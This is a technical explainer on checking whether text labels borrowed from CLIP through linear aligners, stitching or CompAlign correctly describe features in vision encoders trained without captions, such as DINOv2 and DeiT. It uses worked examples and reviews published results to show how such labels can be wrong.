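# Validating Text Labels Transferred to a Vision Model Trained Without Captions

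## What a borrowed label claims, and what could make it wrong

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Other programs use the vector to classify the picture, outline the objects in it or find similar pictures. The numbers are unlabeled, and for most encoders nobody can look up what any of them stands for.

CLIP is an exception. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on images with accompanying text, so that a picture and a sentence describing it end up close to each other in one shared vector space. This makes zero-shot classification possible, which means classifying pictures without any labelled examples of the classes. One writes a short phrase for each candidate class ("a photo of a lake"),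 encodes the phrases with the text encoder, and assigns the picture to the phrase whose vector is nearest. Nearness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Any model with this kind of shared space is called text-aligned.

Many good vision encoders have no text encoder paired with them. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn by self-supervision from images alone, with one copy of the network learning to match another copy's output for a different view of the same picture. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a one-billion-parameter model this way on curated images and distilled it into smaller models, which beat OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on most of the paper's benchmarks. ImageNet classifiers such as DeiT learn to sort photographs into 1,000 named classes, so their outputs have names but their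 internal features don't.

Researchers therefore borrow words from models trained with text, such as CLIP. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) passed the same images through CLIP and an encoder trained without text, then fitted a linear map, the aligner, from that encoder's space into CLIP's. Any phrase CLIP can encode can then be compared with the other encoder's mapped vectors. Other methods match features across the two models. The resulting word is a borrowed label, and the encoder that receives it is the target encoder (Moayeri and colleagues use "target" for CLIP instead).

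The label usually goes to a feature, which can be a direction in the encoder's vector space, a single neuron, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one thing. Sometimes the label goes instead to a component, an attention head or MLP layer whose output adds to the encoder's final representation. Ablation removes what a feature or component contributes, often by replacing its output with its average output over a dataset. Steering sets a feature to a chosen value while the encoder runs, to see what changes downstream. The running example here is a sparse-autoencoder unit in DINOv2 labeled "water".

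### Why a label might transfer at all

Borrowing depends on the two models arranging images in similar ways. If lakes lie near rivers and far from kitchens in both, a simple map can convert one arrangement into the other. Moayeri and colleagues found that a linear map does this surprisingly well across very different architectures and training methods. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that capable models converge towards one representation of the world whatever kind of data they learn from. Much of their evidence was neighbour overlap, the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Two re-examinations in 2026 weakened the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairing of 1,024 images and captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance.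 After they corrected for this, the trend towards global convergence largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours. The share of ten nearest neighbours common to DINOv2 and a language model fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. The overlap held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the pool, at one per cent of its size. They therefore consider the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues found to be coarse, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about one per cent.

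Both results compare an image model with a language model, whereas an aligner joins two image encoders. The evidence for pairs of image encoders is more favourable. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool for pairs within one modality, including DINOv2 paired with CLIP's image encoder, overlap fell by a factor of two at most, compared with a factor of fifty for image and text at the single nearest neighbour. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on Wikipedia images, with a peak overlap of 0.538 between vision models and 0.143 between a vision and a language model. CLIP's own image and text encoders may well match less closely than the two image encoders do. On two sets of captioned photographs, Herbst and colleagues found less overlap between CLIP's image and text vectors than between vision and language models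 that had never trained together. CLIP's training pulls each picture towards its caption, but this does not force the picture and caption to have the same neighbours.

Neighbour overlap is a weak criterion for alignment. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange alignment criteria in a lattice, with neighbour overlap near the bottom and the convergence asserted by the Platonic hypothesis at the top. Neighbour overlap also compares whole images, so a high score doesn't show that the two encoders share any individual feature. On this evidence, a broad borrowed label such as "water" is more likely to be correct than a specific one such as "estuary".

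### What "trained without captions" means

A vision model trained without captions can still be exposed to text, because photographs contain shop signs, bottle labels and road markings, whose letters reach the encoder as pixels. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (October 2026), Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues tested whether an encoder can learn what words mean from such images.

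They printed 1,481 words and names, plus 80 invented pseudowords, on the same 96 photographs, varying font, position, size and colour. The control for each printed image was the same photograph with a scrambled patch in place of the letters, matched in position and colour. To get one "word direction" per word, they subtracted the encoder's vector for the control from its vector for the word, averaged the differences over the photographs, and then subtracted the mean over the whole vocabulary. They then compared these directions to see which words lie close together. Words could lie close together just because they share spelling, so the team chose related pairs that have hardly more letters in common than random pairs of the same length. They also ran an untrained network, whose similarities can only reflect how the words look.

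DINOv2 captures almost none of the meaning of words. In its largest version, the three words nearest to "germany" are "meatloaf", "gatorade" and "heineken". DINOv2 does find words that differ from the query by one letter in 35% to 44% of cases, though the untrained network does so in 33%, so most of that is visual resemblance. But in the two largest models of the next generation, DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B, 60% of country names have their capital among the ten nearest words, slightly more than in CLIP.

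Gjølbye and colleagues then moved from printed words to photographs, testing whether a word direction points towards pictures of what the word names. For each ImageNet class, they averaged the encoder's vectors over about 50 photographs and subtracted the mean of all 1,000 classes. They compared the results with the word directions of 200 class names in the same space, without fitting a map between them. For over half of the names, DINOv3-H ranks the right class first out of 1,000. The table gives the share of queries with the right answer among the ten nearest candidates.

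| Encoder | Country to capital | Word to synonym | Class name to class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (largest) | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.117 | 0.013 | 0.120 |
| DINOv3-H | 0.600 | 0.060 | 0.645 |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| CLIP-B | 0.550 | 0.200 | 0.855 |
| Untrained network | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Chance | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

Text visible in the class photographs does not explain the match. When the team rebuilt the class averages from photographs in which a detector found no text, the mean cosine similarity in DINOv3-H fell only from 0.234 to 0.230. The team has no explanation for why DINOv3-7B does about half as well as DINOv3-H on this test, although it is the larger model from which DINOv3-H learned. The team also does not know where the models' knowledge of word meanings comes from. They may have learned a word's meaning from the scene around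 it or from other words in the same image, and DINOv3's training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, which could supply both. Synonyms remain hard for every vision model in the comparison.

The word "water" therefore has to come from outside for the unit in DINOv2, because the encoder has almost no link between the printed word and actual water. With DINOv3-H, one could in principle skip the aligner by giving the model an image of the printed word and comparing the resulting direction with the feature's. Gjølbye and colleagues did this only for class averages, so it is not yet an established method for single features. In DINOv3, a feature that is active on lakes may also be active on the word "water" printed on a bottle, which is mostly not a problem in DINOv2.

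### Three claims behind one word

Someone who attaches the label "water" to a unit may mean quite different things by it.

The most modest claim is about decoding, that one can tell from the encoder's vectors whether a picture contains water. A small classifier trained on those vectors can support this claim, as can zero-shot accuracy through the aligner. But the claim is about the encoder as a whole. The information might be spread across forty features, none of them specific to water, and the classifier might be using boats as a cue for water.

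Selectivity is a claim about the unit itself, that it responds to water and little else. Testing it requires looking for images of water that leave the unit inactive (such as a puddle or a full glass) and dry scenes that activate it (such as a blue tarpaulin or a desert horizon). The usual practice of inspecting a unit's top-activating images covers only part of this. If the top twenty images all show lakes, that is good evidence about what activates the unit strongly, but no evidence about the thousands of images that activate it moderately or the lakes it misses.

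The strongest claim is that downstream results depend on the unit because it carries information about water. "Downstream" here means a readout, such as a classifier head, a segmentation head or an image search, since an encoder by itself only produces vectors. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into beaches and deserts, and ablating the unit changes its answers. This shows that the classifier depends on the unit, but not that it does so because of water. If the unit also carries information about flat horizons, the classifier may have been relying on the horizon, and the label would then be the wrong explanation for a real effect.

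In practice, one of these claims can be true of a unit when another is false. A unit can be an excellent water detector that the readout doesn't use, so the claim about selectivity is true but the claim about use is false. A unit without clear selectivity can still affect the output a great deal. Success through a map also doesn't establish what the features inside are like. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Smith and colleagues and one by Kumar and colleagues, in which models agree in function but their internal representations do not align. Gjølbye and colleagues likewise say that their evidence concerns representations, not downstream behaviour.

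### Where the error can enter

The aligner can cause a wrong label. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that a map between two spaces may change the meaning of what it maps, so they allow only an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a fixed offset. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The fit minimises the average error over many images, so the aligner can map a concept that appears in few of them badly even when the average error is low. The aligner also learns from vectors of whole images, while a feature is one direction inside such a vector. Mapping that direction by itself therefore gives the aligner an input unlike anything in its training data.

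CLIP can also introduce errors. Its image encoder responds to written words as well as objects, and Gjølbye and colleagues cite earlier work that found CLIP neurons active for a concept whether a picture shows it or spells it out. If the top-activating images of our unit are plastic bottles with "water" on the label, a method that shows those images to CLIP may well return "water". But DINOv2 barely recognizes printed words, so it was more likely responding to the shape of the bottle. The label then describes something that CLIP detected and the target encoder did not. CLIP also learns less about whatever captions leave out. For example, people who post a photograph of a heron presumably seldom mention that it is standing in water.

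The list of candidate words affects the label because some word on the list is always the nearest. A unit that responds to shiny surfaces will get "water" if the only candidates are "water", "grass" and "sand". Words can also be ambiguous, which is why Gjølbye and colleagues dropped "crane", both a bird and a machine, from their class names. In DINOv3-H, the classes for laptops and notebook computers are so close together that the word for one can be matched to the other. The list may also change the vectors themselves. Forty-three names appeared in both of the team's vocabularies, printed in identical images, but received different word directions because the mean that the team subtracted depended on the other words. The same dependence affects any labelling method that centres its text vectors over the candidate list.

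The last source is the set of images used to fit the map, which for Moayeri and colleagues was ImageNet's training set. If water in these images nearly always appears with boats, the fit has little information to distinguish the two, and the map can place a boat feature from the target encoder near "water" in CLIP's space. Held-out images from the same collection will not reveal this error, because boats and water appear together there too and the score stays high. Detecting it requires pictures that show one without the other, such as a boat on a trailer or a bathtub containing only water.

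## Text-to-Concept: zero-shot accuracy through a linear map

The quickest way to check an aligner is to classify images with it. If it maps an encoder's vectors close to the right class names in CLIP's space, it has apparently preserved some of their meaning. Moayeri and colleagues introduced both the aligner and this check in Text-to-Concept. Their accuracies are good, but they support the aligner's labels for single features much less than one might expect.

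### Fitting the aligner

The fit requires pictures but no labels. For each photograph x in ImageNet's training set, Moayeri and colleagues had two vectors, f(x) from the target encoder and c(x) from CLIP's image encoder (the ViT-B/16 version). The aligner consists of the matrix W and the offset b that minimise the average, over all photographs, of

‖Wᵀf(x) + b − c(x)‖²

This is ordinary least squares, with one linear regression for each coordinate of CLIP's space. The team first had to rescale the vectors, because some encoders' vectors vary so little that limited numerical precision spoils the fit. Six passes of gradient descent were then enough.

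Text-to-Concept scored the linear map's fit on held-out photographs in two ways. The first was R², the share of the variation in the second model's coordinates that the map predicts. R² exceeded 0.6 for many pairs of models, which can still leave nearly 40% of the variation unpredicted, and it does not show which concepts were lost in that remainder.

Retained accuracy is the accuracy of the second model's classifier on vectors mapped from the first model, divided by its accuracy on the second model's own vectors. When the second model is CLIP, its text vectors for the class names can serve as the classifier. Supervised vision transformers even gained accuracy when their mapped vectors were given to other models' classifiers, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to the transformers' richer representations. But a map that perfectly reproduced the second model's vectors would also reproduce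 its mistakes, so any accuracy beyond the second model's own must come from how well the first encoder separates the classes. Retained accuracy therefore depends partly on the encoder, not only on the quality of the map.

To get a vector for a phrase, the team inserted it into templates such as "a bad photo of the {}" and "a photo of the small {}", encoded each sentence with CLIP's text encoder and averaged the results. Some datasets had their own single prompt, such as "a swatch of the color {}". Classification then works as it does in CLIP, except that the picture's mapped vector replaces CLIP's image vector.

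This procedure differs from labelling features. Apart from the offset and the normalisation, comparing a mapped picture with a text vector t is the same as comparing the encoder's original vector with the direction Wt. Zero-shot accuracy therefore tests directions that the aligner constructs for given words. Labelling a feature instead means mapping its direction d to Wᵀd and finding the nearest phrase. The two procedures would agree if the matrix were a pure rotation, but they generally don't when it is fitted by regression. The nearest phrase to a feature can then be "water" even though the feature's direction is quite different from the one the aligner builds for "water".

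### What Moayeri and colleagues found

Text-to-Concept argues that zero-shot accuracy can serve as a quantitative measure of the text vectors' quality, because accuracy is higher when the vectors fit the pictures of their classes better. The target encoders had about 25 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet. CLIP itself, with about 80 million parameters and far more training data, was meant as an upper bound.

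Self-supervised vision transformers, trained without any class labels, reached 85% accuracy on a 17-way task with coarse animal categories such as salamander, turtle and lizard, where chance is 6%. Accuracy was also far above chance for textures, shapes and colours.

Most encoders barely beat guessing on handwritten digits and on house numbers. An adversarially trained ResNet (one trained to resist small malicious changes to its input) was about twice as accurate as the others on handwritten digits but still far below CLIP, which also had trouble with them. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the encoders may have no notion of what distinguishes one digit from another. The aligner is an equally plausible cause, because it was trained on ImageNet photographs, in which digits are seldom the main subject. Low zero-shot accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the encoder lacks a concept. Training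 a classifier directly on the encoder's vectors for digit images would distinguish between the two explanations.

Most encoders recognised colours better than CLIP did. The test used eleven images, one plain patch per colour, so each patch changes the accuracy by about nine percentage points.

The team also tested the method on real photographs with finer labels, using RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet images in ten classes that annotators had labelled for 28 attributes. They mapped the vectors of a ResNet-50 and scored every photograph by its similarity to each attribute's text vector. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random photograph with the attribute scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Parts of objects did best, some almost perfectly. Colours were the least reliable, which fits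 poorly with the result on the patches.

The same 28 scores were fed to a concept bottleneck model, a linear classifier whose only inputs are a picture's concept scores. It sorted the photographs into the ten classes with 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% that a linear classifier achieves from the annotators' true attributes. This is weaker evidence that the names are right than it seems, because a linear layer can use any 28 numbers that separate the ten classes, whatever they are called. The accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a classifier using 28 random directions.

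### Why attributes are a better test than classes

Class accuracy measures a forced choice among a set of names, and the encoder can use any cue that separates them. To tell a salamander from a lizard, for example, it may rely on the wet leaves under the animal. An attribute test takes one word at a time and compares its score with what annotators saw in each picture. Because several classes can share an attribute and members of one class can differ in it, an attribute test is much closer to a test of selectivity.

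It still leaves a loophole. Suppose a lookup table replaced the encoder and returned an arbitrary code for each class, the same code for every truck and another for every ship. Given enough dimensions, least squares would map each code to CLIP's average vector for that class. Zero-shot accuracy on those classes would be excellent. The AUROC for "wheels" would be too, because trucks have wheels and ships don't, even though the table contains no information about any individual picture beyond its class.

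Only attributes that vary within a class would expose the lookup table. In RIVAL10 the true attributes almost determine the class, so the class presumably also largely determines the attributes, especially parts. Colour varies more within a class, and it had the worst scores. One would expect this pattern if much of the attribute score came from recognising the class, though there are other possible explanations, such as CLIP's colour vectors being poor. Computing AUROC separately within each class, for instance on blue trucks against other trucks, would stop class recognition from raising the score and would need no extra annotation.

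### A map that passes the test and mislabels the feature

Correlation between concepts causes a similar failure. Suppose two numbers summarise every photograph in the fitting set, the amount of water and the amount of bird. Both are standard normal (mean zero, variance one), and their correlation is 0.9 because most of the birds are ducks and gulls. CLIP's space has a coordinate for each, but the target encoder represents only the amount of bird.

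Regression must now predict both of CLIP's coordinates from "bird" alone. The best prediction is the bird value itself for the bird coordinate and 0.9 times that value for water. The bird feature therefore maps to (0.9, 1) in (water, bird) coordinates. Its cosine similarity is 0.999 with the phrase "waterbird", which lies at (1, 1), but only 0.74 with "bird", the correct label, and 0.67 with "water". Anyone who labels the feature with the nearest phrase will call it a waterbird detector, although it would respond just as strongly to a bird away from water.

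None of the usual measures gives a warning:

| Measure | On images like those of the fit | With the correlation removed |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the bird coordinate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Water or land, zero-shot accuracy | 86% | 50% |
| AUROC for "water" | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The 86% comes from the formula 1 − arccos(0.9)/π, which gives the chance that two normal variables with correlation 0.9 fall on the same side of their means. The AUROC is 0.5 + (2/π)·arcsin(0.9/√2), and replacing 0.9 with a correlation of 0.64 gives 0.8, the average AUROC on RIVAL10. An encoder with no information about an attribute could therefore reach 0.8 through one moderately strong association.

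The label becomes wrong at a lower correlation than one would expect from the accuracy. "Waterbird" is nearer than "bird" at any correlation above 0.41, and at 0.41 the encoder distinguishes water from land correctly only 64% of the time.

The error comes from what the encoder fails to represent. If it represented water and bird separately, regression with enough images would recover both correctly even at a correlation of 0.9, because each coordinate would have its own predictor. This is omitted-variable bias, in which a predictor picks up the effect of a missing variable correlated with it. Transferred labels are therefore most likely to be wrong where the target encoder and CLIP differ in what they represent, and those differences are what someone studying an encoder trained without captions wants to learn about.

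### Changing the text side and keeping the encoder

If zero-shot accuracy measured what an encoder's features represent, it should not change while the encoder stays the same. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) reports figures that bear on this. Its method, dino.txt, uses neither CLIP nor the aligner. It starts from locked-image tuning, which freezes the image encoder and trains a text encoder to place captions near their images in the embedding space. In the plain version, DINOv2's image features stay fixed and only the text embeddings change.

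| Frozen image encoder | Training on the text side | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pretrained text encoder, 12 million captioned images | 70.0% |
| DINOv2 | Text encoder from scratch, pool of 2.3 billion pairs | 78.8% |
| DINO | Pool of 2.3 billion pairs | 71.3% |
| I-JEPA | Pool of 2.3 billion pairs | 67.7% |
| MAE | Pool of 2.3 billion pairs | 52.3% |
| DINOv2 with two trainable layers on top | Larger text encoder, better-balanced data | 81.4% |

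The first two rows differ by almost nine points with identical image vectors. Whatever a "water" unit in DINOv2 responds to, it responds to the same thing in both. The encoder matters too. DINO, I-JEPA and MAE, in the middle rows, also learned from images alone, and the scores range over 26 points with the same text training, though the encoders also differ in size and architecture. Accuracy therefore depends on both the image encoder and the text side. If accuracy rises from one version of a labelling method to the next, the gain may come entirely from better text vectors, in which case it is not evidence that the labels fit the encoder's features any better than before.

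The 81.4% in the last row comes from the full recipe, which includes two trainable layers that adapt the image side to the captions, so part of that gain may not come from DINOv2's own features. Class accuracy can also stay the same when the correspondence between pictures and sentences changes a lot. Adding the two layers barely changed classification accuracy (79.8% before, 79.7% after), but it raised the share of captions for which the model found the right photograph in COCO, a standard set of captioned pictures, from 35.1% to 42.1%.

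The class names also matter. On ADE20K, a dataset for labelling every region of a scene, Jose and colleagues replaced the official class names with words closer to the ones people use in captions. This improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by 2.1 points without changing any model. They also found regions of bathroom wall that the system had labelled "shower". The boundaries were correct in that test, so the error probably came from the surroundings, as in the waterbird mistake, but here on real photographs.

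### What model stitching does and does not show

An aligner is a special case of model stitching. To stitch two networks, researchers join the early layers of one to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer and freeze everything else. If the hybrid performs about as well as the second network, they call the two compatible at that point. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) argued in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that such a layer has too little capacity to do more than align the two halves, and that stitching is therefore a good way to compare what networks have learned. In Text-to-Concept, CLIP's text vectors replace the second network's later layers.

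Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) soon raised doubts in *Model Stitching*. They got high accuracy from joining layers at very different depths, and suspected that the stitch finds some other representation that happens to produce similar results. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built cases in which the two halves could not share information. They trained one network on plain colour patches and another on grey handwritten digits, and stitched the first into the second, with each colour standing for a digit. The digit network alone classified digits with 99.0% accuracy. The hybrid received only colour patches, with no digits in its input, and sorted the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried.

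In a harsher variant, Smith and colleagues discarded the first network. They drew a random vector for each class, added noise around it, and stitched the resulting clusters into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. From the fourth block onwards, accuracy was 100%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network on real photographs. In the corresponding experiment with digits, accuracy fell when they increased the noise. They conclude that stitching works largely because the vectors form tight clusters, whatever the clusters contain. However, a network trained to ignore texture reached at most 49.2% accuracy when they stitched it into the standard ImageNet model.

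These stitches learned from class labels, unlike Text-to-Concept's aligner. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó et al., 2021) had already distinguished the two kinds of training. Task-loss matching adjusts the stitch until the hybrid gives the right answers. Direct matching, which Moayeri and colleagues use, adjusts it until the first network's vectors resemble the second's.

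Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, used each method to find the most similar layer to every layer of a network within that same network, which should be the layer itself. Direct matching was always correct, while task-loss matching was correct for 64% of layers in ResNets and 24% in small vision transformers. They attribute the errors to stitches that produce vectors unlike any the second network normally receives, but which it happens to classify correctly.

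Moayeri and colleagues also trained an aligner directly for ImageNet classification instead of by regression. It scored about 5 points higher than the regression aligner on tasks resembling ImageNet, but about 11 points lower on unrelated tasks (textures, shapes, colours, house numbers, hair colour). Someone who chose between the two by ImageNet accuracy would therefore pick the aligner that preserves other concepts less well. Anyone who reports a high score should state which loss they used to train the aligner.

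Direct matching also has problems. When Balogh and Jelasity compared networks that differed only in their random starting point, they could use the matching error to identify the corresponding layer in 92.5% of cases for ResNets but only 25% for vision transformers, the family that includes DINOv2. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, a text-aligned model. Even when the vectors at the join agreed almost exactly, the final vectors could differ considerably, especially when the join was at an early layer. They attribute this to later layers amplifying small mismatches. An aligner has no later layers, but a small average error still doesn't guarantee that any single feature is matched well.

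The most relevant result for labels is in Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained a classifier on small photographs in which a coloured mark indicated the class. It relied on the marks so heavily that it was barely better than chance on unmarked photographs. Then they stitched it into an ordinary classifier that had learned from the objects. In the deep layers, every training method, including direct matching, gave high similarity between the two classifiers. Regression had connected "has the cat mark" to "looks like a cat" because the mark and the cat always appeared together in the fitting images, as water and bird do above.

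### Controls

Moayeri and colleagues reported neither of the two simplest controls, an aligner fitted on shuffled pairs and one fitted on an untrained encoder.

Shuffling means pairing each picture's vector with CLIP's vector for some other picture before the fit. Shuffling across the whole dataset isn't very informative, because least squares will map every picture to roughly the same point, CLIP's average, and accuracy will be at chance. It is more useful to shuffle within classes, so that one truck's vector is paired with CLIP's vector for another truck. The aligner can then learn only what trucks have in common. If zero-shot accuracy hardly drops, then it never depended on matching individual pictures, and it cannot support labels finer than the classes. As far as I know, this test needs only ImageNet's pictures and class names.

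An untrained encoder has the right architecture but random weights, so any accuracy it achieves through the aligner comes from the pixels, the architecture and the fitting of the aligner. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) included such encoders in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, where they trained a linear map from image encoders to a language model that then wrote captions. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, a 2025 theory paper, proposes the same comparison as a measure of the "unwanted learning" in a stitch. For Text-to-Concept, the comparison would be most interesting on the colour patches, because even a random network's output depends on the colour of a plain patch, and a linear map might need little more than that to succeed.

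Merullo and colleagues' captions also show how a language model can add its own correlations. After correctly writing "the beach", it may continue with "building a sandcastle" because such phrases follow one another in text, whether or not the encoder detected a sandcastle. Merullo and colleagues tested for this with a "blind" model that answers questions about a picture without access to it. Labelling methods that generate phrases instead of choosing from a list need the same check.

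Held-out concepts test whether the map generalizes beyond the data it was fitted on. Moayeri and colleagues came close to this test by fitting aligners on photographs from randomly chosen ImageNet classes. About a third of the classes was enough to reach full accuracy, though that trial mapped into SimCLR, another self-supervised network, rather than CLIP. This is good evidence that the map is more than a list of class-to-class correspondences. But leaving out the class "pelican" doesn't leave out water, which also appears in pictures of ducks, ships and lakesides. Holding out water would require removing every picture that contains it, and few datasets have the annotations for that.

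An aligner trained on class labels can raise accuracy by learning the task itself. As a further control, Mai and colleagues measured this effect by inserting the same trainable layer into each model by itself. Their DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 hybrids still did better, so combining the two encoders improved accuracy beyond what the layer added. This control is uninformative for a least-squares aligner, because the best map from CLIP to itself changes nothing.

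None of these would catch the waterbird problem, because accuracy for "water" stays high as long as the test birds are mostly on water, even if their species is new to the aligner. As with boats and water, the test images have to show one concept without the other. Athanasiadis and colleagues ran a version of this test by fitting stitches on images with class-specific marks that were absent from both networks' training data. They then swapped the marks between classes and measured how much agreement was lost, and found that all the standard methods depended on the marks. In a labelling project, one can do the same with photographs of birds on land and of water without birds, and count only the accuracy for "water" that remains as support for the label.

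Testing on decorrelated images reveals the error but doesn't correct the map. To correct it, Athanasiadis and colleagues propose fitting the map on synthetic images. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the first network's vector is nearly the same as for the original. The new image preserves what that network responds to, while everything it ignores can change. In the constructed example, the new images would keep their bird value while their water value varied freely, so regression would send the bird feature to (0, 1) and the nearest phrase would be "bird". In their experiments, the similarity between the network that had learned the marks and the one that had learned the objects fell to chance, and the dependence on exchanged marks often shrank to almost nothing. They tried this only with image classifiers, and it is an open question whether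 CLIP gives usable vectors for images that began as noise.

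## Mapped labels compared with labels from a model's own classifier

Zero-shot accuracy compares words with pictures. A second label that did not come through CLIP would help check a label on part of an encoder. DeiT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, can supply one because its last step, a classifier head, holds a vector for each of the 1,000 named classes in the encoder's own space. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, labelled DeiT's components once with these class vectors and once through CLIP. On average, fewer than two names in ten agreed.

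### Splitting the representation into contributions

Each block in a vision transformer has attention heads, which move information between parts of the picture, and an MLP, which transforms each part separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so the final representation z is a sum of contributions, z = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) worked out this sum for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Other architectures would each need a new derivation, so Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote RepDecompose, a procedure that finds the terms automatically.

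RepDecompose starts from z and works backwards through the operations that produced it. It follows both branches of an addition, and applies a linear operation, such as a matrix multiplication, to each term separately, which leaves the total unchanged. When it reaches a non-linear operation, it stops and records the vector there. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector using its own mean and standard deviation, is not linear, but RepDecompose makes it linear by treating those two numbers as constants for each picture.

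For DeiT, Balasubramanian and colleagues kept 65 heads and MLPs from the last layers as separate components and combined everything earlier into one term. They measured only each component's direct contribution to the final vector. If an early head detects water and a later head passes that information on, the method attributes the contribution entirely to the later head. A component's label therefore describes what it adds directly to the final vector, which may be only part of what it does.

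### One map for each component

Moayeri and colleagues fitted their single aligner only on whole representations. CompAlign, the second part of Balasubramanian and colleagues' method, instead fits a separate linear map fᵢ for each component by minimising

average of [1 − cos(Σ fᵢ(cᵢ), z_CLIP)] + λ Σ ‖fᵢᵀfᵢ − I‖

The first part of the loss is the cosine distance between the sum of the mapped contributions and CLIP's vector for the same picture. The second part penalises maps that are far from orthogonal (an orthogonal map only rotates or reflects), and λ, here 1/768, sets the strength of the penalty. The fit needs no class labels and used at most one pass through ImageNet's validation photographs.

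Without the penalty, different sets of separate maps can fit equally well, because the first part constrains only their sum. Suppose two heads produce identical contributions, which are large whenever there is water in the picture. Both maps could send these contributions to "water". But the fit is just as good if one map sends them to "water plus dog" and the other to "water minus dog", because the "dog" terms cancel. Both heads would then have the wrong labels, even though the sum is right.

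Balasubramanian and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. They want a head that responds mainly to shape and only a little to texture to keep that order after mapping, and they want strong components to stay stronger than weak ones. They therefore require that if ‖u‖ ≤ ‖v‖, then ‖fᵢ(u)‖ ≤ ‖fᵢ(v)‖, and also ‖fᵢ(u)‖ ≤ ‖fⱼ(v)‖ for any other component's map fⱼ. The theorem states that these two conditions together force fᵢᵀfᵢ = kI for every component, with the same constant k, so each map must be an orthogonal map multiplied by a common scale.

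If two vectors have equal length, each is no longer than the other, so their images must also have equal length. The map therefore stretches every vector by the same factor. It also preserves angles, because lengths determine angles through the identity u·v = ¼(‖u+v‖² − ‖u−v‖²). (The paper prints a plus sign instead of the minus, but the argument holds with the correct sign.) If two maps are applied to the same vector, neither image can be longer than the other, so both maps have the same factor.

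The conditions are much stronger than the stated aim requires, since they cover every possible vector, while a head's contributions may vary in only a few directions. They can't hold exactly if CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the target encoder's. DeiT-B/16 has 768 and the usual ViT-B/16 version of CLIP has 512, and no linear map from 768 dimensions to 512 preserves every length. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the map preserves meaning, since a map that rotates "water" onto "sand" satisfies both conditions. Only the first part of the loss penalizes such a map.

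### How TextSpan picks the names

Balasubramanian and colleagues used TextSpan, an algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, to turn contributions into words. It takes a component's contributions for many pictures and a pool of candidate names, each with a vector. TextSpan computes the dot product of each candidate's vector with the contribution for each picture, then the variance of these products across the pictures. The candidate with the highest variance becomes the first name. TextSpan then removes that candidate's direction from all the contributions and the other candidates' vectors, and repeats the search until it has the required number of names.

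Gandelsman and colleagues ran it on CLIP with 3,498 descriptions generated by ChatGPT. Some heads received lists with an obvious theme, such as shapes or colours, but others did not. One explanation the researchers consider is that the pool contained no description of the property those other heads track.

Variance does not depend on sign, so a head that strongly lowers the score for "red wolf" in some pictures can have "red wolf" on its list. A list will also seldom contain near-duplicates such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", because once TextSpan has chosen one, the removal step leaves little of the other's direction.

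### The comparison

The candidates for the reference list were the class vectors of DeiT's own head. This gives the names a concrete meaning, because the dot product of a class vector with a component's contribution is the amount that the component directly adds to the score for that class. For the borrowed list, the inputs to TextSpan were the mapped contributions and CLIP's text vectors for the same classes. Each list had ten names, and the match rate is the share that the two lists have in common, averaged over the components.

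| Map from DeiT to CLIP | Match rate | Cosine distance to CLIP's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty (CompAlign) | 0.185 | 0.17 |
| Two random lists of ten from 1,000 | 0.01 | |

The chance level in the last row is 10 in 1,000, the probability that a name on one list would also be on the other by chance. CompAlign's labels match 18 times as often as that, so the map clearly carries some information about individual components, although more than eight in ten names differ.

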